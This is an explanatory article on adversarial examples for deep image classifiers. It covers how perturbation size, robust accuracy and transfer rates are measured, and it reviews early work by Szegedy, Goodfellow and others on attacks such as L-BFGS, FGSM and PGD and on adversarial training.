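# Adversarial examples in deep networks: closeness to clean inputs, random noise, transfer between models, and the accuracy cost of robustness

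## What adversarial examples are and how their properties are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph that a network labels correctly until an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts that people barely notice. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 found such images very close to correctly classified ones. Researchers were already fooling linear spam filters in 2004, but they did not require the change to be as small as possible until they began attacking deep networks.

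Researchers have measured how close adversarial examples are to clean inputs, how deliberate changes compare with random noise, how often an example made to fool one model also fools another, and how much accuracy on clean inputs a model loses when it is trained to resist them. The results depend a good deal on the measurement method.

### Classifiers, losses and decision boundaries

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 values in all, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function that takes this list, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. A deep network is a classifier built as a chain of simpler functions, called layers, whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set during training.

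Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given image. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and takes $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1, it is about 2.30.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss rises or falls as one number changes a little. Training uses the slopes for the network's parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the slopes for the pixel values, using back-propagation, the chain-rule procedure that *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes for training. The slope for each pixel value gives the direction in which to change that value to make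 the network more wrong.

Each image can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. The decision boundary is where the classifier's two highest scores tie and its answer switches from one class to another. An adversarial example lies across this boundary from a clean image, but close enough that a person would give both the same label.

Most of the experiments use one of three labelled image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each made up of 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution.

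### The size of a change

The perturbation $\delta$ is the difference between the changed image and the clean one, value by value. Two norms, or measures of length, account for most of the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2},$$

and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. A perturbation that moves every value a tiny amount has a small L-infinity norm however many values it touches. A perturbation confined to one pixel can have a modest L2 norm and a huge L-infinity norm.

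If each of the $d$ values changes by the full L-infinity limit $\epsilon$, the perturbation has an L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, the largest that limit allows. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale used in image files. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.4, so the largest L2 length is about 1.74. The table gives the same conversion for the L-infinity limits in a large evaluation by Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

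| Data set | Values per image | L-infinity limit | L2 length if every value moves that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

The norm of a perturbation is a proxy for whether the changed image looks the same to a person, and it can be wrong in both directions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which people hardly notice but which produces a large norm. Shifting a white digit two pixels sideways on its black background changes some values along its edge from 0 to 1, more than three times the MNIST limit. Conversely, a change with a small norm can alter what people see if it removes an important edge or corner. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial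 Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images and concluded that the norms do not correlate with human judgement. They also tested fifteen other measures of image fidelity as possible replacements.

Researchers still use norms, mostly because they are exact. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that a norm limit matches real threats poorly, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails against small-norm changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. The converse does not hold, since a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still fail on a rotated picture.

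### Shortest distance and robust accuracy

There are two standard ways to measure robustness. The first is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer on each image and report the mean or median size. The second is to fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest size allowed, and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within that budget. When $\epsilon = 0$, this equals the clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly.

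Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a method for deciding whether an image has an adversarial example within a given distance can also find the distance to the nearest one, by binary search over distances. The robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly when clean and whose nearest adversarial example is more than $\epsilon$ away.

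A single summary figure can still mislead. Suppose one model's images all lie 0.06 from the boundary, while half of another's lie at 0.01 and half at 0.11. The mean distance is the same, but at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors therefore recommend plotting the attacker's success rate against the budget, up to the budget at which the attack succeeds on every image.

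Clean accuracy should be reported beside either number, because a useless model can be perfectly stable. A classifier that labels every image "cat" gives the same answer however the input is perturbed, but it is right on only one in ten CIFAR-10 images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that small networks collapsed to a single fixed answer under adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs generated against its current state.

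### Projected gradient descent

Trying perturbations at random is a poor way to find the worst one. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors give the arithmetic: if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient. In the L-infinity version that Mądry and colleagues used, it runs like this:

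1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of each slope matters here, because the L-infinity norm charges the same price for moving one value or all of them.
4. Return any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest allowed value, and keep everything between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
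5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, each step is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. The method is called descent, although it increases the loss, because this is the same as descending the negative of the loss. For example, if a pixel's clean value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, the step size is 2 and the slope stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays at 108 unless the slope changes sign. For an L2 budget, the attack shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length instead of clipping each value.

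An attacker can take more steps, or restart from many random points and keep whichever attempt succeeds. Both lower the accuracy measured on the same network. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness, accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was 93.2% against 40 steps of 0.01 from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack went from 7 steps to 20.

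### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack produces a specific image, so anyone can check that the model misclassifies it and measure its distance from the original. That distance is an upper bound on the true shortest distance, because the attack may have missed a nearer adversarial example. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within the permitted distance, since a better search might have found one. The share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Lower bounds require a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer.

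Such proofs can take a lot of computation. The exact problem is NP-complete, so with every known method, the work grows extremely fast with problem size in the worst case. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) notes that even approximating the shortest distance is NP-hard for the common ReLU networks, whose units output zero or pass their input through. But on small networks, researchers have obtained exact answers and used them to see how much the attacks had missed.

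Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a proof search to find the true minimum distance to an adversarial example for inputs to an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. The search finished in 38 of 90 L-infinity cases. In those cases, a strong attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, close to the true minimum's average of 0.038. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the distance the attack found, because following the gradient had led the attack into a local optimum.

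Tjeng and colleagues computed exact error rates for MNIST networks of one design, each trained for robustness at a given budget. At a budget of 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11% of test images, while they existed for 4.38%. At 0.3 the figures were 22.70% and 25.79%, and at 0.4 they were 39.22% and 48.98%, so relying on PGD would have overstated the last network's robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

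On larger networks, attacks can only be compared with each other. Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of four attacks on 49 published models and counted a model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeded. The resulting robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points below it for 13 of them. One MNIST model fell from a published 64.25% to zero. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 87.14%, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

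A model's gradients can vanish without the model becoming more robust. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every answer the same, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to 0, so PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

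Some robustness claims can be shown to be false without running an attack. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier can give that grey image only one answer.

### Transfer between models

PGD requires the model's gradient, so the attacker must have the model. An attacker who doesn't have the model they want to attack (the target model) can make an adversarial example on a different network (the source model) and try it on the target. If the target model also misclassifies the example, it has transferred. The transfer rate is the fraction of examples that transfer, but researchers have used different denominators to calculate it.

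The transfer rate depends on which images are counted in the denominator. For example, a test set might have 1,000 images, of which both models classify 800 correctly when clean. An attack on the source model succeeds on 720 of those 800, and the target model then misclassifies 360 of the 720 and none of the other 80. The transfer rate is 50% if the denominator is the 720 successful attacks, 45% if it is the 800 images both models classified correctly, and 36% if it is all 1,000 images.

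All three measures are defensible. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the fooling rate as the most popular measure. This is the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target, here 360 out of 720, or 50%. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) divides the same 360 by the number of images that both models classify correctly when clean, which gives 45%. *TRS* (2021) counts the cases in which both models are right on the clean image and wrong on the changed one, which make up 36% of all 1,000 images. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues against this kind of joint counting because the rate then also depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack worked on the source, so a weak attack would look like poor transfer.

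The fooling rate avoids that problem, but without a further restriction it includes images that the target model gets wrong anyway. A target with a clean accuracy of 80% will misclassify about a fifth of images even if the perturbation has no effect on it, and counting those errors would give a transfer rate of 20%. A misclassification can be evidence that the perturbation had an effect only if the target classifies the clean image correctly. With both precautions, the transfer rate is the share of images that the target misclassifies among those that both models get right when clean and on which the attack fooled the source.

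The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance, such as "ostrich", and the example transfers only if the target model also classifies it as "ostrich". Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate when both are measured on the same examples. Published rates are not always measured that way. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports the untargeted rate as a share of all examples that fooled the source model, but the targeted rate as a share of only those that the source model classified as the chosen class.

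## 2013 to 2014: misclassified images found next to correctly classified ones

Until 2013, most people working on image recognition assumed that a network with high test accuracy would also correctly classify images almost identical to the ones it had already got right. KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, an early commentary on the result that contradicted this belief, calls it the smoothness assumption, meaning that two inputs very close together should, with high probability, get the same class. Deep networks had attracted interest because they seemed to generalize much further, for instance to the same object seen from another angle, where nearly every pixel is different. Test accuracy could not show whether the assumption held, because a test set contains ordinary photographs, and the particular small changes an attacker would pick almost never occur by chance.

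Computer security researchers had less faith in classifiers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of such attacks to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues that year, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, got spam past linear filters by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. Biggio and Roli object to histories that start with deep networks, because later researchers rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew.

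The security paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) described an attack very close to the later ones on images. Much like PGD, it followed the gradient of a classifier's score downhill and projected the input back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance. The attack first made a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, misclassify a handwritten "3" as a "7". It was then tested on malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector, and an attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 files. Small neural networks seemed much harder to fool, but mostly because their gradients were close to zero and the attack stalled. Adding a term that pulled the malicious file towards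 legitimate ones allowed the attack to continue.

### Searching for the nearest misclassified image

Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013. ICLR (2024), a machine-learning conference, later made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences. The paper's attack is targeted. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $l$, it looks for the shortest perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

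$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l \text{ and } x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. The first condition is the awkward one. It either holds or fails, and gives an optimizer no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the network's loss for class $l$, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour that class:

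$$\text{minimize } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to } x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that uses recent gradients to estimate the function's curvature and take better steps than it could from the current gradient alone. The constant $c$ sets how strongly distance from the original image is penalized. If $c$ is very large, the optimizer hardly changes the image and the class stays the same. If $c$ is very small, the perturbation can be larger than necessary. The best value is therefore the largest $c$ that still produces class $l$. The paper specifies the smallest, which appears to be a mistake. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the search as finding the $c$ that gives the nearest adversarial example.

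This procedure would find the shortest perturbation if the loss were convex, with no local dips to get stuck in. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the distances that Szegedy and colleagues reported are upper bounds on the shortest distances.

### How near the images were

They measured the size of a perturbation as the root mean square change per pixel value,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2},$$

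which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For MNIST, $\sqrt{n}$ is 28, so a distortion of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 length of 2.8.

On MNIST they attacked six small models. Three were linear classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Two were networks with two hidden layers, of 100 or 200 units each. The last put a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its own input. The attack brought every model's accuracy down to zero, at these average distortions:

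| Model | Test error on clean images | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, 100 + 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 + 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.058 is about 15 grey levels out of 255, which is visible on a plain black background but leaves the digit easy to read. Fooling the linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay took more than twice as large a change as fooling the better networks, but that classifier got a fifth of clean test digits wrong.

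AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, misclassified photographs after an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples, or less than two grey levels. The paper shows some of these pictures, which AlexNet classified as ostriches even though a person could not easily tell any of them from the original. The attack also worked on a car detector built on a much larger network that had learned its features from ten million YouTube images. Szegedy and colleagues reported finding a close adversarial example for every network and every image they tried.

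Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made MNIST digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, though their distortion was only about 0.06. The network with two hidden layers of 100 units made no errors on training images with noise of 0.1, and misclassified 5% of them with noise of 0.3.

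### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were accidents of a particular network's training by giving the examples made for each MNIST model to the other five. If they were, a perturbation fitted closely to one network's decision boundary should be harmless to another network, which starts from different random parameters and ends up with its own boundary. The table shows the percentage of images that each target model got wrong.

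| Source of the change | Distortion | Linear 0.0001 | Linear 0.01 | Linear 1 | 100 + 100 | 200 + 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear 0.01 | 0.10 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear 1 | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200 + 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
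| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| No change | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

When adversarial examples made for one model are tested on another, the error rate ranges from 2% to 87.1%, but these rates count every training image, including those the target model misclassifies even without a perturbation. The linear classifier with weight decay 1 misclassifies 21.2% of unmodified training images, so an error rate of 21.1% or 22.7% on adversarial examples from another model is not evidence of transfer. The columns for the two networks with hidden layers are easier to interpret because both networks classify all their training images correctly, so every error comes from the perturbation.

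In those two columns, examples from the sources with the largest perturbations caused the most errors. The 100 + 100 network misclassified 35.9% and 48.1% of the examples from the two linear models with heavier weight decay, which had distortions of 0.10 and 0.14. It misclassified only 2% of those from the lightly regularized linear model, at 0.062. Distortion doesn't explain all of the differences, since the same network misclassified 20.3% of the examples from the 200 + 200 network, at 0.065, but only 9.4% of those from the autoencoder, at 0.086. Each source model has its own typical distortion, so this table can't separate the effect of distortion from the effect of the model.

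A second experiment tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two networks on the first half, one with 100 + 100 hidden units (A) and one with 123 + 456 (B), and a third on the second half, again with 100 + 100 (C). They then perturbed test images and tried each adversarial example twice, first with its minimal perturbation and then with that perturbation lengthened in the same direction to a distortion of 0.1.

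| Source → target | Shared training images? | Error at minimal size | Error at distortion 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | yes | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | yes | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | no | 5.9% | 43% |
| B → C | no | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → A | no | 8.2% | 27% |
| C → B | no | 8.2% | 50% |

As a baseline, Gaussian noise at a distortion of 0.06 produced errors of 2.2% to 2.6%, and at 0.1 they were still under 3%, about the same as on clean test images. The 5.9% error from A to C was only a few points higher, but when the same perturbations were made about 60% larger, they fooled network C on 43% of images. Taken alone, the 5.9% figure could therefore understate how well adversarial examples transfer between networks with different training data.

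The size of the perturbation largely determines whether an adversarial example transfers. A minimal example stops just past the source model's decision boundary. If the target model's boundary lies slightly further in the same direction, the example doesn't reach it, but a longer perturbation does. Biggio and colleagues had similarly advised attackers to go well past the boundary, because an input that only just crosses it fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little. Shared training data mattered too, since at a distortion of 0.1, examples made for either of the two networks trained on the same half of the data fooled the other almost every time.

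Transfer also weakened an early objection to taking adversarial examples seriously. KDnuggets pointed out that making one requires access to the model, and that a spammer can see which emails Google's filter stops but is unlikely to obtain the filter itself. An attacker who can rely on transfer doesn't need the filter. In 2013, however, the evidence for transfer came only from small models that classified handwritten digits, none of them convolutional like AlexNet.

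### Rare but everywhere

Szegedy and colleagues had to explain how a network could classify nearly every test image correctly but misclassify a nearly identical version of each one. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy extremely low-probability pockets of the input space, so a test set almost never contains one, but that these pockets are dense, like the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two numbers, however close, yet a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. They added that they didn't really know how often adversarial examples occur.

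The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true, because a network's scores change continuously with the pixel values. If the correct class has a clear lead on an image, the network also correctly classifies every image in a small ball around it. By the same argument, an image that the network misclassifies by a clear margin is surrounded by a ball of other errors. Adversarial examples therefore fill regions with some volume, at some distance from the clean image, unlike the rational numbers, which have zero volume. The guess could still hold in a weaker form, that these regions are close to nearly every image but random sampling seldom hits them, which is consistent with the noise experiments.

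The paper's own table was also evidence against the pocket explanation. A linear classifier assigns each class a convex region with flat sides, which has no room for scattered pockets of error. But the linear classifier with the lightest weight decay had adversarial examples at a distance of 0.062, about as close as those of the networks with hidden layers. In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed an explanation based on linearity instead.

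### Bounds from the layers

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to measure instability from the parameters alone, without running an attack. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $L \cdot d$. In a chain of $K$ layers, each layer can stretch whatever the one before it passes on, so for the whole network $\phi$

$$\|\phi(x+r) - \phi(x)\| \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K \, \|r\|.$$

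A layer that computes $\max(0, Wx + b)$ has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the greatest factor by which the matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector, because setting negative values to zero never moves two points further apart. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability could arise as early as the first layer.

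The product of the eight bounds is about 790,000. A small Lipschitz constant $L$ would guarantee robustness, because if the top class leads by a score of $m$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below $m / (\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change the answer. For a lead of 10 and a constant of 790,000, this rules out adversarial examples only within a distance of about 0.000009. The attack found adversarial examples on AlexNet at an L2 distance of about 2.5, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

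A large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist either, as the paper says. The bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a perturbation, but the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the previous layer never produces. Scaling up the scores also raises the bound without moving the decision boundary.

### Doubts at the time

The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He found the Lipschitz argument unpersuasive because the constant describes the whole input space, while the puzzle concerns what happens near particular images. He accepted that the structure of the perturbation mattered as well as its size. However, his slides list the noise behind the 51%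 figure as 0.1 instead of the paper's 1, which makes the contrast look ten times smaller than it was.

Shalizi also asked whether the problem had anything to do with neural networks, and suggested that someone try the same search on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had already fooled one with a gradient attack, but they had not looked for the shortest perturbation. David Choi, who was in the audience, wondered whether the high number of dimensions alone explained the problem, since most of the volume of any high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. In 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of a ball's volume is in the outermost 1% of its radius, so unless the margin between classes is very wide, most points might be close to some boundary. Theorists later worked out when most points are close to a boundary, and why random noise still rarely crosses it.

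Shalizi also suggested that the networks were doing exactly what they were trained to do. Even ten million images leave large gaps around each one, and a training procedure that scores a network only on those images does not penalize errors in the gaps. Martin Azizyan, also at the meeting, made the related point that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs, as had been guessed, without any effect on its average error.

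If the gaps were the trouble, the obvious remedy was to train on adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues had tried. They mixed a pool of these examples into the MNIST training data for a 100 + 100 network, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. The error on clean test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. This first evidence therefore suggested that adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on clean images rather than reducing it. But generating each example with L-BFGS was too slow for larger networks, and Shalizi suspected that the extra training might just be "shifting around the adversarial examples". The paper did not report how far the retrained network's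 adversarial examples were from the clean digits.

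## 2014 to 2016: the linear explanation and the search for the shortest perturbation

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers. The guess about scattered pockets had rested on the opposite assumption, that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

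### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and chooses a class by the sign of the total score, $w^\top x + b$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. That perturbation is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it changes the score by

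$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the mean size of a weight. An MNIST digit has 784 inputs. With a mean weight size of 0.05 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, the score moves by $0.25 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 9.8$, although each pixel contributes only 0.0125 on average. Suppose the clean score is −5, which logistic regression converts into a 0.7% probability of the positive class. The changed score of 4.8 gives 99.2%.

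The attacker doesn't need the whole budget to change the answer. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that brings the score to zero is

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

which here is 5/39.2, or about 0.13 per pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the L-infinity norm of such a perturbation stays the same as inputs are added, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to their number. They called this "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights and ignores much stronger patterns in the image. They also argued that a classifier should not respond to changes below 1/255, which an 8-bit image file cannot record. Their MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 times as large, but they argued that people can still read the digit because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper.

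Designers make deep networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. A ReLU unit is linear wherever its input is positive. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so it is linear over whole regions of the input space. If a network is close to linear around an image, an attack derived for linear classifiers should work on it too.

### The fast gradient sign method

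Near a clean image $x$, a linear approximation to the loss is

$$L(x + \eta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the perturbation that raises the approximate loss most is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient per image, while the earlier L-BFGS search solved a series of optimization problems for each one. It is the same as a single PGD step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean image. For two-class logistic regression, it finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget exactly. On a classifier that told 3s from 7s, it raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25.

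Other models did little better. The table gives the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues measured and, where they reported it, the average probability that a model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Data set | Budget | Error on attacked images | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear scores) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
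| Average of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The last two MNIST rows show tests of rival explanations. Neither averaging twelve networks nor using a model that learns what digits look like helped much. Averaging should have cancelled the errors if they were specific to each network, and the other model might have been expected to detect unusual digits. Even when the attack used the gradient of only one of the twelve networks, the average of all twelve misclassified 87.9% of the digits.

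These perturbations were far from the shortest possible. Changing every value by 0.25 gives a root mean square change of 0.25, about four times the size of the L-BFGS perturbations on small MNIST networks. The error rates are evidence that one gradient is enough to find a harmful direction, but they provide little information about how close the inputs are to the decision boundary.

### Broad regions and shared mistakes

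Goodfellow and colleagues tested the pocket idea by moving one image of a 4 along the fast gradient sign direction, from large negative values of $\epsilon$ to large positive ones, and plotting a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and once the image had left the narrow range that the network classified correctly, the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide stretch. The errors along that line therefore formed a continuous region. The plot can't show how wide the region is in other directions, but it is hard to reconcile with isolated points of error.

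Linearity could also explain transfer. If separately trained networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, they should have similar weights, be fooled by perturbations in similar directions, and agree on the wrong class. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested the ones that fooled it on two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network scores each class by how close the input is to a stored centre, so its score falls off in every direction instead of rising steadily in one, as a linear classifier's does.

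The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class on 54.6% of these examples, and the RBF network did so on 16.0%. Much of that difference arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When each was wrong along with the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. These figures imply that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the examples and the RBF network about 29%.

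The 84.6% agreement fits the linear account well. The 54.3% agreement is harder to interpret, since it is far above the 11% expected from guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's answer 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is itself partly linear, but they did not claim that linearity explained every shared error. Some digits resemble each other more than others, and two quite different classifiers could share a mistake for that reason alone.

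When attacked directly at a budget of 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits. Its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits, so a user could discard its doubtful answers. RBF units also tolerate little variation in the input and so generalize badly. Deeper networks were built from these units, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data.

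### Adversarial training without a visible cost

The new attack was cheap enough to run inside the training loop. At each update, Goodfellow and colleagues took the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on the same image after a fast gradient sign step against the current network:

$$\tilde{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\left(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\, y\right).$$

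Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's clean test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the network was enlarged from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, it overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, five runs of the larger network averaged 0.782%. Adversarial training also cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the 17.9% appears to be for the larger network. Training on random noise of the same size left the error on attacked digits between 86% and 91%.

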